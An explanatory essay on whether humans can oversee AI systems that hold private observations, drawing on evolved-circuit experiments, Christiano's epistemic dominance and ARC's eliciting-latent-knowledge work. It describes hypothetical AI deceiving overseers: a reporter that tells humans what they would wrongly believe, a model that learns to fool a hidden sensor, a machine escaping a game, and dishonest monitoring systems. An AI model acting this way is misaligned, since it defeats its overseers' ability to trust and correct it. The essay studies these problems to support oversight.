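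Thompson and Layzell learned more from the circuit's ancestors. When a pulse ended, the first ancestor to respond to frequency began to oscillate at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency, although the two had identical logic diagrams.

Part of the final circuit oscillated in a similar way. Thompson and Layzell worked out how the other cells turned this oscillation into a steady output, and reproduced that stage in simulation. Their analysis also explained how the disconnected cells affected the circuit. These cells lay on or beside the paths of signals whose timing was critical, and changing the delays on those paths in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells on the chip.

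They explained nearly everything that happened after the pulse, but never established how the pulse's length affected the oscillation. They guessed that electric charge slowly built up or drained away in a part of the chip that wasn't meant to store it. They ruled out several alternatives, including heat from the circuit itself, but couldn't confirm the guess.

### An oscillator that picked up radio signals

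Layzell had built a board with about 1,500 electronic switches that could connect plug-in components in almost any arrangement. He used it with ten transistors to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal, with a target of 25,000 cycles a second. Oscillators usually get their timing from a capacitor, a component that stores charge, but Layzell left capacitors out. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), give the score as

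a + k (f_min / f_max) (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 samples, and k is a constant. The score was highest for a strong, steady signal at the target frequency. Layzell rewarded strength even when the output was just noise, because ten randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate and the procedure needed something to start from.

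The second part of the formula counted only if the frequency was above 60 cycles a second. The researchers set this limit so that a circuit wouldn't get credit for picking up stray hum in the laboratory from British mains electricity, which runs at 50.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. Some other circuits scored well, but on an oscilloscope, an instrument that displays a changing voltage, their signals were weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs. The circuits earned good scores because their signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds that each measurement lasted. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as an antenna. They were connected to an open switch with a very high electrical resistance, so even a faint signal could affect the circuit. If someone held a hand near one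 of these circuits, its output voltage rose, and the voltage fell again if the person was earthed. This confirmed that the input was very sensitive, though it didn't identify the source of the signals.

*Radio emerges from electronic soup* (2008), a popular account, describes a circuit that stunned engineers by turning itself into a radio receiver. Bird and Layzell also call the circuit a radio, but they say only that it "seems" to have amplified signals in the air. Those signals were interference from computers, not broadcasts.

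Some other circuits worked only while the oscilloscope used to observe them was plugged in, because current flowed to earth through it. The researchers confirmed this by adding an equivalent resistance to a simulated circuit, which then worked. Some oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby workbench was unplugged. Reloading the same settings made them work again with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the same order as before.

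### What belongs on the list of inputs

Before the experiment, Layzell could have listed the inputs to his oscillators as a power supply and some switch settings, both of which he understood. For some circuits, the list should have included signals from the office computers. The first premise of the argument from comprehensible inputs, that people can understand every input, was false in practice for these circuits because people can't understand an input they don't know exists. He also could not tell from a good score that the list was incomplete.

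For the same reason, the data processing inequality does not apply here. It assumes that a program has access to the outside world only through its given inputs, and the radio was another means of access.

Thompson's circuit is slightly different because charge building up on the chip was part of how the machine worked, rather than a source of information about the laboratory. It therefore casts doubt on the second premise. People understood the operations "and" and "or", but the chip was also doing something else. Someone who worked through the 1,800 bits by hand as logic would get the wrong answer, as Thompson and Layzell's simulation did.

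*Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) compares a system's basic sensors and actions to the letters of an alphabet. Most learning systems can only form new words from the letters they have, but the evolved radio added a letter, a new sensor for radio waves. The paper argues that this couldn't have happened in a simulation, because a programmer has to decide in advance which parts of the environment can affect the circuit. A simulation of Layzell's board would have contained radio waves only if the programmer had thought to include them.

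This also limits how far the experiments apply to current AI. Engineers design ordinary computers so that stray charge and interference almost never change a 0 into a 1, and Thompson deliberately removed those protections. His circuits were also tiny and had no beliefs. The procedure that selected them didn't reason or go looking for evidence, as a more capable system might, so the experiments show nothing directly about intelligence. They do show that even blind trial and error can find a method that experts would have expected to fail. (An agent that can do this deliberately, using facts people lack, has what some writers call strong uncontainability.)

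More encouragingly, investigators later worked out much of the explanation with fairly ordinary instruments, and they could use it to predict what would happen if they disturbed a cell. But understanding 32 cells took a lot of ingenuity, and a central part of the explanation was still missing.

### Whether testing would have been enough

Davidson asked other researchers whether anyone should use such circuits in engines or medical equipment. Inman Harvey, who worked at the same research centre as Thompson, wondered who would guarantee a safety-critical part that nobody understood. Pierre Marchal, a Swiss computer engineer, was less worried, since nobody tests every possibility inside an ordinary microprocessor either. Both thought the answer was exhaustive testing, because if a chip works under all likely combinations of inputs and conditions, it doesn't matter how it works inside.

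Testing a circuit under likely conditions is difficult because somebody has to list those conditions. A tester who hadn't thought of the soldering iron would have left it plugged in for every test, and the circuit would have passed. Tests are also short, while a fault might take months to appear. Thompson and Layzell's partial explanation helped with this second problem. They still couldn't say how the circuit measured time, but they had found that every high pulse returned it to the same stable logical state, which made a slow build-up of errors very unlikely.

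Thompson proposed scoring each circuit during evolution on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on one chip's peculiarities would score badly. This should discourage circuits from depending on any condition the experimenter varies, but they could still depend on something that stayed the same throughout.

For many years, few people could repeat this kind of work, because the manufacturer discontinued Thompson's chip and kept the settings of later ones secret. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used a newer chip whose settings other engineers had worked out. They evolved an oscillator on one chip and loaded it onto three others of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third ran at a completely different frequency. When they refrigerated the original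 chip, it produced no output for several minutes, until it had warmed up. They were still trying to recreate Thompson's tone circuit when they published.

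## A system that makes its own observations

Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines asking someone from the 10th century how people a thousand years later might cool a house. They might suggest building it somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but they would never suggest an air conditioner. Even if they saw the exact blueprint for one, they wouldn't expect it to work, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity could drive a compressor.

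They could see every line of the blueprint, and their brain was as good as a modern engineer's. They lacked only the results of experiments that people would carry out over the following centuries. The evolved circuits at Sussex picked up radio signals by accident, but a superintelligence with its own instruments could look for evidence deliberately. It would then have private observations, meaning evidence about the world that its human overseers lack, and the first premise of the argument from comprehensible inputs would no longer hold.

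### Strategies that depend on unknown facts

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it knows facts that people don't and can use them in strategies that people wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. An agent can outthink people without meeting this definition. Nobody could reliably predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, without being able to play at least as well, but Deep Blue used no facts about chess pieces that its opponents lacked. The air conditioner, by contrast, works through physics that the 10th-century householder has never heard of.

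An agent can be strongly uncontainable in some areas and not in others. At tic-tac-toe, no agent that stays within the game can beat a person who knows the basic strategy. Arbital describes a hypothetical machine that goes outside the game by using its transistors as a radio, getting onto the internet and paying a bystander to punch its opponent.

There are two main reasons to expect strong uncontainability. The first is that some areas, such as human psychology, are complicated and poorly understood. People have often been surprised by how others manage to influence them. The second is that history suggests present knowledge is incomplete. People in the 10th century couldn't have anticipated the 20th, although they belonged to the same species, and it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know all the laws that matter.

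But people know some areas very well. Chemists have measured the rules of chemical reactions precisely and know how those rules arise from the behavior of molecules, so they can be confident that no agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. The apparent absence of alien visitors is weaker evidence that no agent can travel faster than light, since it would be harder to explain if a sufficiently clever agent could.

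The historical argument seems too general, because knowledge has not grown evenly. Over the past century, people have learned little new about the physics of household objects and a great deal about biology. A superintelligence's proposal for a new drug is therefore more likely to depend on facts that humans don't know than its proposal for a bridge.

### Four ways for evidence to stay private

Suppose a system that monitors a dam recommends emptying the reservoir, and the engineer on duty doesn't know why. She might be able to find out by asking for the system's evidence, depending on why she doesn't already have it.

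The system may simply have a gauge reading from deep inside the wall that she hasn't seen. Once she sees that the strain has doubled since morning, she understands the recommendation about as well as anyone could.

There may instead be too many readings. Ten thousand sensors that each take one reading a second produce about 315 billion in a year, and she would need ten thousand years to look at them at one a second. A summary such as "the wall has moved four millimetres since March, and it is moving faster each week" might be enough, and she could check it against the raw data for a few hours chosen at random. But if the warning depends on thousands of faint correlations, like the patterns in retinal photographs, there may be no short summary that fully explains it.

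Some readings mean little without a new theory. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, a discrepancy now put at about 43 arcseconds, or roughly a hundredth of a degree, per century. Astronomers shared the data freely but couldn't explain it until 1915, when Einstein produced general relativity, his theory of gravity. Anyone sharing the readings before then would have had to share the theory too for others to understand them, and physics students can now learn both.

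Finally, the system may have kept its experience only as trained intuition. Perhaps it learned from the histories of a thousand dams, and training adjusted its weights after each one without keeping the readings. It could give the engineer its weights, but she couldn't do much with them. Even if someone recovered the original records, she might have to learn from them case by case, and could end up with a good intuition that she couldn't explain either.

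### Ignorant or incapable

A defender of human understanding can reply that lacking a system's private data leaves people uninformed but doesn't show any limit to what they can understand. A 10th-century householder who took a course in physics would see why the air conditioner works, and the engineer would understand too if shown the hidden gauge. On this view, the argument from comprehensible inputs needs only a slightly different conclusion, that people could understand everything a system produces if they had everything it had received.

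This is a good reply to anyone who treats the air conditioner as proof that some ideas are beyond people, but Yudkowsky doesn't. He asks separately whether a superintelligence would have abilities that humans couldn't understand even after seeing them used and hearing them explained, just as a chimpanzee couldn't understand an air conditioner. The householder's confusion isn't evidence of such abilities, because a few lessons would clear it up.

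But the repaired conclusion is about what people could understand in principle, and the engineer has to decide tonight. Even with lessons, people might never catch up. If a system made discoveries faster than people could study them, its overseers would fall further behind each year, even if they were capable of understanding every discovery.

The reply also assumes that there are reasons to share. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who helped propose AI safety via debate, doubts that there always are. A person who thinks one tower of cards looks more stable than another, or that some code will be hard to maintain, may only be able to explain that the judgment comes from long experience and that such judgments have usually been right. People sometimes accept a scientific theory for a similar reason, because its predictions have come true. Scientific theories worry Christiano less because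 they are usually very simple, while an intuition may depend on millions of learned details.

In *Towards formalizing universality*, he gives a mathematical example of a method that could work well without its users knowing why. The task is to forecast whether the stock market will go up today. The method fills in a square table A, in which each row, and the column with the same number, stands for some uncertain claim. Claim 0 is that the market will go up. The entry A(i, j) plays the part of the probability that claims i and j are both true, so it has to obey certain rules:

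- If claim i is known to be true, then A(i, j) = A(j, j).
- If claims i and j together imply claim k, then A(i, j) is at most A(i, k).
- No weighted sum of the claims (counting true as 1 and false as 0) can have a square whose average is negative.

Many tables obey these rules. The method picks the one with the largest determinant, a number calculated from all the entries, and takes its forecast from A(0, 0).

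If the forecasts keep coming true, someone who has watched them has good evidence that A(0, 0) is reliable, but may not know what the other rows stand for or why the largest determinant should have anything to do with the stock market. Christiano can give a partial argument for this method, but he points out that finding such an argument is a separate problem from finding the method, and may be much harder. An argument that people could understand might also be far longer than the method itself. He doesn't expect every good way of reasoning to have a clean argument for it.

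If there is no argument beyond the record, the engineer isn't missing a reason or failing to understand one. Something about dams must still make the intuition reliable, and researchers might discover what it is. Until then, the system may have no better explanation than she does.

### Ten observations and one number

A person can sometimes adopt a system's conclusion without having its evidence. Suppose the engineer and the system both start with odds of 1 to 99 that the dam has a serious crack, which is a probability of 1%. The system then makes ten private observations. Each is twice as likely if there is a crack as if there isn't, and they are independent of one another. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by two for each:

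1/99 × 2¹⁰ = 1,024/99.

The odds are now 1,024 to 99, so the probability of a crack is 1,024/1,123, or about 91%. If the system reports only this figure and the engineer trusts the system completely, she should assign the same probability to a crack.

She now has the right number but none of the reasons for it, so it is hard for her to notice mistakes. If all ten readings came from one faulty sensor, for instance, they would count as at most one observation, and the odds would be 2 to 99, or about 2%. An engineer who saw the readings might recognise the fault, and would also know which part of the wall to inspect.

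The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same prior probabilities, update them by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities for an event, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. The result holds even if neither person has revealed any evidence.

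The theorem doesn't guarantee that they have combined what they know. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and shows one to Ann and the other to Bob. Each says there is a 50% chance that the coins match. Neither learns anything about the coins from the other's answer, so they continue to agree, although together they have enough information to be certain.

An engineer and a superintelligence might not meet Aumann's conditions anyway. The system's prior comes from training that she probably can't examine. If her own prior odds were 1 to 9,999, the same ten observations would raise her probability to only about 9%. She could calculate that figure if the system reported how strong its evidence was, but not from the 91% alone.

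Doubt about honesty lowers the figure further. If, after hearing the report, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the system made it up, her probability should be 0.9 × 91% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 82%. But a surprising report should also make her more suspicious. Suppose she had thought beforehand that 10% of such systems would claim 91% whatever they had observed, and consider 100,000 dams, of which 1,000 have cracks:

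- Dishonest systems monitor 10,000 of the dams and make the claim about every one. About 100 of those dams have cracks.
- Honest systems monitor the other 90,000, of which 900 have cracks. Since an honest, well-calibrated system is right 91% of the time when it says 91%, these systems can make the claim about at most 987 dams, even if they find every crack.

There are up to 10,987 claims, and at most 1,000 of those dams have cracks. The engineer should put the probability at about 9% or less. If only one system in a thousand were dishonest in this way, the upper limit would be about 84%. A recommendation that seems very unlikely to be right therefore needs an exceptionally trustworthy source, unless people can see some of the evidence themselves.

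### What an overseer would have to know

Training a system to report its evidence honestly is difficult because people can reward an honest answer only if they can recognise one. Christiano calls information *accessible* if people can check it themselves, or if a model that has learned to report checkable facts would also report it correctly. For example, a model trained to predict the next day's weather might also predict next month's well. He calls all other information *inaccessible*.

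His main example is a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. People can check each prediction against what she says. To predict her well, the model may need a detailed representation of her thoughts, but nobody can check its answer to "What is Alice thinking?" The model might learn to translate its representation into a true description, or it might learn to give whatever answer will most please the questioner. Both would do well in training, and the pleasing answer may be easier to learn because it doesn't require translating the representation.

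This is partly a problem of competition. Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by testing which option improves some easily measured number. It would use up everything it couldn't measure, such as customer goodwill and code quality. He fears that people who relied only on accessible information would similarly lose out to AI systems that could use all of their own information. People need access to one particular quantity, how well things are really going, to get what they want, whereas a dangerous system could pursue almost any goal that benefits from influence.

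Christiano therefore sets a demanding standard for oversight, roughly that the overseer should know everything relevant that the system knows. The overseer could be a large team with AI assistants and access to the system's training data and internal activity.

To define the standard, let E be the expectations of someone judging the arrangement from outside, and let E₀[X] be the overseer's estimate of a quantity X. Let Φ be any simple fact about what the overseer and the system believe. The overseer *epistemically dominates* the system, from the judge's point of view, if

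E[X | Φ] = E[E₀[X] | Φ]

for every X that stays within fixed limits. In other words, the judge goes on trusting the overseer's estimate whatever she learns about the system's. Suppose the overseer puts the chance of a crack at 30% and the system puts it at 80%. If the overseer has already taken account of everything that led the system to 80%, the judge should stay at 30%. An overseer who hasn't seen the system's ten observations fails this test, because a judge who heard both estimates would have good reason to move toward the system's.

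An overseer who met the standard would be hard to trick. If the system proposed a computer with a hidden flaw that an attacker could use, the overseer would know about the flaw. Christiano calls the definition preliminary. One problem is that the overseer has to know everything the judge knows, so the equation fails if X is a number the judge has just thought of. He also doubts that any of the practical overseers he describes would meet the standard without further ideas.

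### The diamond and the cameras

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Its 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge* is about how to train a model to report facts it has learned but its human trainers can't see. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the standard example, in which a diamond sits in a vault with several cameras, and a model predicts very well what the cameras will show over the next hour. People want to know whether the diamond will really stay there, but a thief could put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of a camera, and the recording would look the same as if the diamond were still there.

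The model may represent the screen, since this could help it predict what the camera will show. People could try to train a second program, a reporter, to answer questions using the model's internal activity. They would give it thousands of cases in which they were sure what had happened and reward it for correct answers. Two very different reporters would get full marks:

- A *direct translator* finds the model's own representation of the diamond and reports whether the diamond is there.
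- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the cameras would conclude, and reports that.

They disagree only when the cameras mislead people. Adding such cases to the training data would help, but people can label only the tricks they have detected. A reporter could learn to recognise those tricks and still report what a person would mistakenly believe had happened when fooled by a trick that nobody has discovered.

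ARC describes the core difficulty as finding a map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. If the two used the same concepts, the map would be fairly simple. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* raises the possibility that training can produce kinds of understanding that human-comprehensible science couldn't reach with a similar amount of computing. In that case, the model's private knowledge might have no ready translation into human concepts, even if a research community with good tools looked for one.

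*Some thoughts on human abstractions* applies the problem to the concept of a tree. A model that predicts people's behaviour benefits from predicting what they will call a tree, including a papier-mâché tree good enough to fool them. It has less use for a concept that covers only real trees. Even if a model inferred that people wanted the truth, it might be unable to provide it. If it predicted camera images of a room by simulating every molecule there, it would still have to work out which molecules made up a tree. The main hope in the post is close to Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, but its author expects a model's concepts to move further from human ones as the model becomes more capable.

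People don't have to rely on the reporter alone to check on the diamond. They can open the vault or install a sensor that the thief didn't plan for. But if the model also predicts what the new sensor will show, a plan that fools the cameras might fool the sensor too.

### What a falling apple can reveal

Private observations are a more serious problem if a superintelligence could learn a lot from very little data. Yudkowsky thinks it could learn an enormous amount. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), the stars begin to flicker, sending an exceptionally intelligent human race one binary digit a second. After about a month and a half and 4,194,304 digits, the flickering stops for ten years. The digits form a picture from a universe with five dimensions of space. By the third picture, people have worked out much of that universe's physics. They eventually outwit the aliens who sent the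 message, for whom the contest lasts three days.

In the same piece, Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that data can reveal only so much, since one more binary digit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But twenty digits could in theory pick out one theory from a million, and a single webcam frame contains millions of digits.

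titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, replies that most of those digits have no bearing on the question. In Newton's theory all masses attract one another, but two falling apples don't visibly move together. Two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of

Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

This would give each apple an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. (titotal's figure is about ten times too small, which doesn't affect the argument.) After ten seconds, each would have moved little more than a billionth of a metre. A gentle breeze pushes an apple with billions of times as much force. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, he needed very heavy balls, a delicate balance and a case to keep out draughts.

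The webcam images also fit many other theories. The ground might pull on everything equally, the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the apple might be an animation. titotal's own pictures of an apple and some grass were generated by computer programs that contained no theory of gravity.

The odds calculation for the dam shows why more frames wouldn't help. An observation changes the odds between two theories only if one theory makes it more likely than the other does. Newton's theory and general relativity predict the same webcam images of an apple, so each frame multiplies the odds by one, and even a million frames would leave them unchanged.

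Yudkowsky's defenders can point out that he claimed only that the superintelligence would think of the theory. Someone completely at home with curved geometry might find general relativity as natural as Newton's theory, and so take it seriously before any evidence favored it. This is possible, and titotal is partly arguing against a stronger claim. A summary in LessWrong's rerun of *That Alien Message* suggests more modestly that a huge team of experts could deduce something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames. Even two frames seem slightly too few if the team has only the apple's motion to go on, since they give only a speed, and it takes a third frame to reveal acceleration.

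A superintelligence limited to a webcam could think of many theories that its overseers had never considered, but it couldn't tell which of the equally good ones was true without experiments designed to distinguish between them.

### Agents that learn from experience

Some AI researchers want to build systems that run such experiments. In 2025 David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, announced an "era of experience". They think AI trained on human data is approaching its limits and future agents will learn mainly from what happens when they act. Sutton presented the same idea in a public lecture, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025).

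Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn over long streams of experience instead of short conversations, and to act and observe through many channels besides human dialogue. They expect rewards to come from signals in the environment, such as the measured strength of a new material, instead of a person's judgment of whether an action looks good. They also expect agents to plan and reason in ways that aren't limited to human terms. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* quotes their claim that more efficient ways of thinking "surely exist, using non-human languages".

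An agent of this kind could have all four sorts of private observation. It might see things nobody else saw, in quantities nobody could read, and interpret them with theories nobody had learned. Much of its experience would remain only in its weights. Rewards from the environment would also remove one reason for its plans to make sense to people, because a plan could earn a high reward without anyone approving it first.

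Silver has since started a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to train agents without any human data. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes a machine that could derive the laws of physics from first principles. This is an investor's description of what the company hopes to build, and titotal's argument applies to it because first principles can't determine which of several consistent theories describes the actual world.

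Automated laboratories have been less independent. In May 2025 FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, described Robin, a system that proposed an existing eye drug, ripasudil, as a treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin chose experiments and analysed the results, but people did the lab work, so they had all the evidence too. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed mixtures for making a protein without living cells. Robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures in batches, and the model used the results to choose each new batch. The cost of making the protein fell by about 40%.

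Reading all 36,000 results would be tedious, but scientists at both companies could look up any of them and already knew enough chemistry to interpret it. They could also make the protein with the cheaper recipe and check the cost.

### Measurements of one's own

People can often test a conclusion that they couldn't have derived. If somebody builds the air conditioner and turns it on, the 10th-century householder can feel the room get colder without understanding the blueprint.

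Such a test can provide strong evidence even to a listener who doesn't trust the system at all. Suppose she again starts with odds of 1 to 99, and tries a test that comes out positive 95% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. One positive result multiplies the odds by 19, which raises her probability that the claim is true to about 16%. A second, independent positive result raises it to 78%, and a third to 99%. This is higher than the 91%, and she doesn't have to rely on any of the system's private observations to reach it.

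The tests have to be independent of one another and of the system. Three thermometers with the same fault are little better than one, and a thermometer that the system controls may be no more reliable than the system's own reports. So some researchers suggest hiding a sensor from the model that guards the diamond. If the model's plans looked good on the known cameras but bad on the hidden sensor, people would have caught a problem. However, the hidden sensor would lose much of its value if they kept training the model on its readings, because the model might learn to produce good readings on that sensor too.

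Outsiders can also re-examine a machine's data. In 2023 researchers in Berkeley reported that the A-Lab, an automated laboratory, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reviewed the published X-ray measurements and argued that the laboratory had misread many of them and made no new materials. They could do this because the measurements were public and came from a technique chemists already knew.

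People's measurements can miss effects they haven't thought to look for. From about 1930, manufacturers filled refrigerators, and later air conditioners, with chlorofluorocarbons, which seemed ideal because they didn't burn or poison anyone. The machines passed any test a householder would have thought to run, but the gases were destroying the ozone layer, which no measurement in the home could have shown. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases might do this, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica, where their colleagues had been measuring ozone from the ground since the 1950s.
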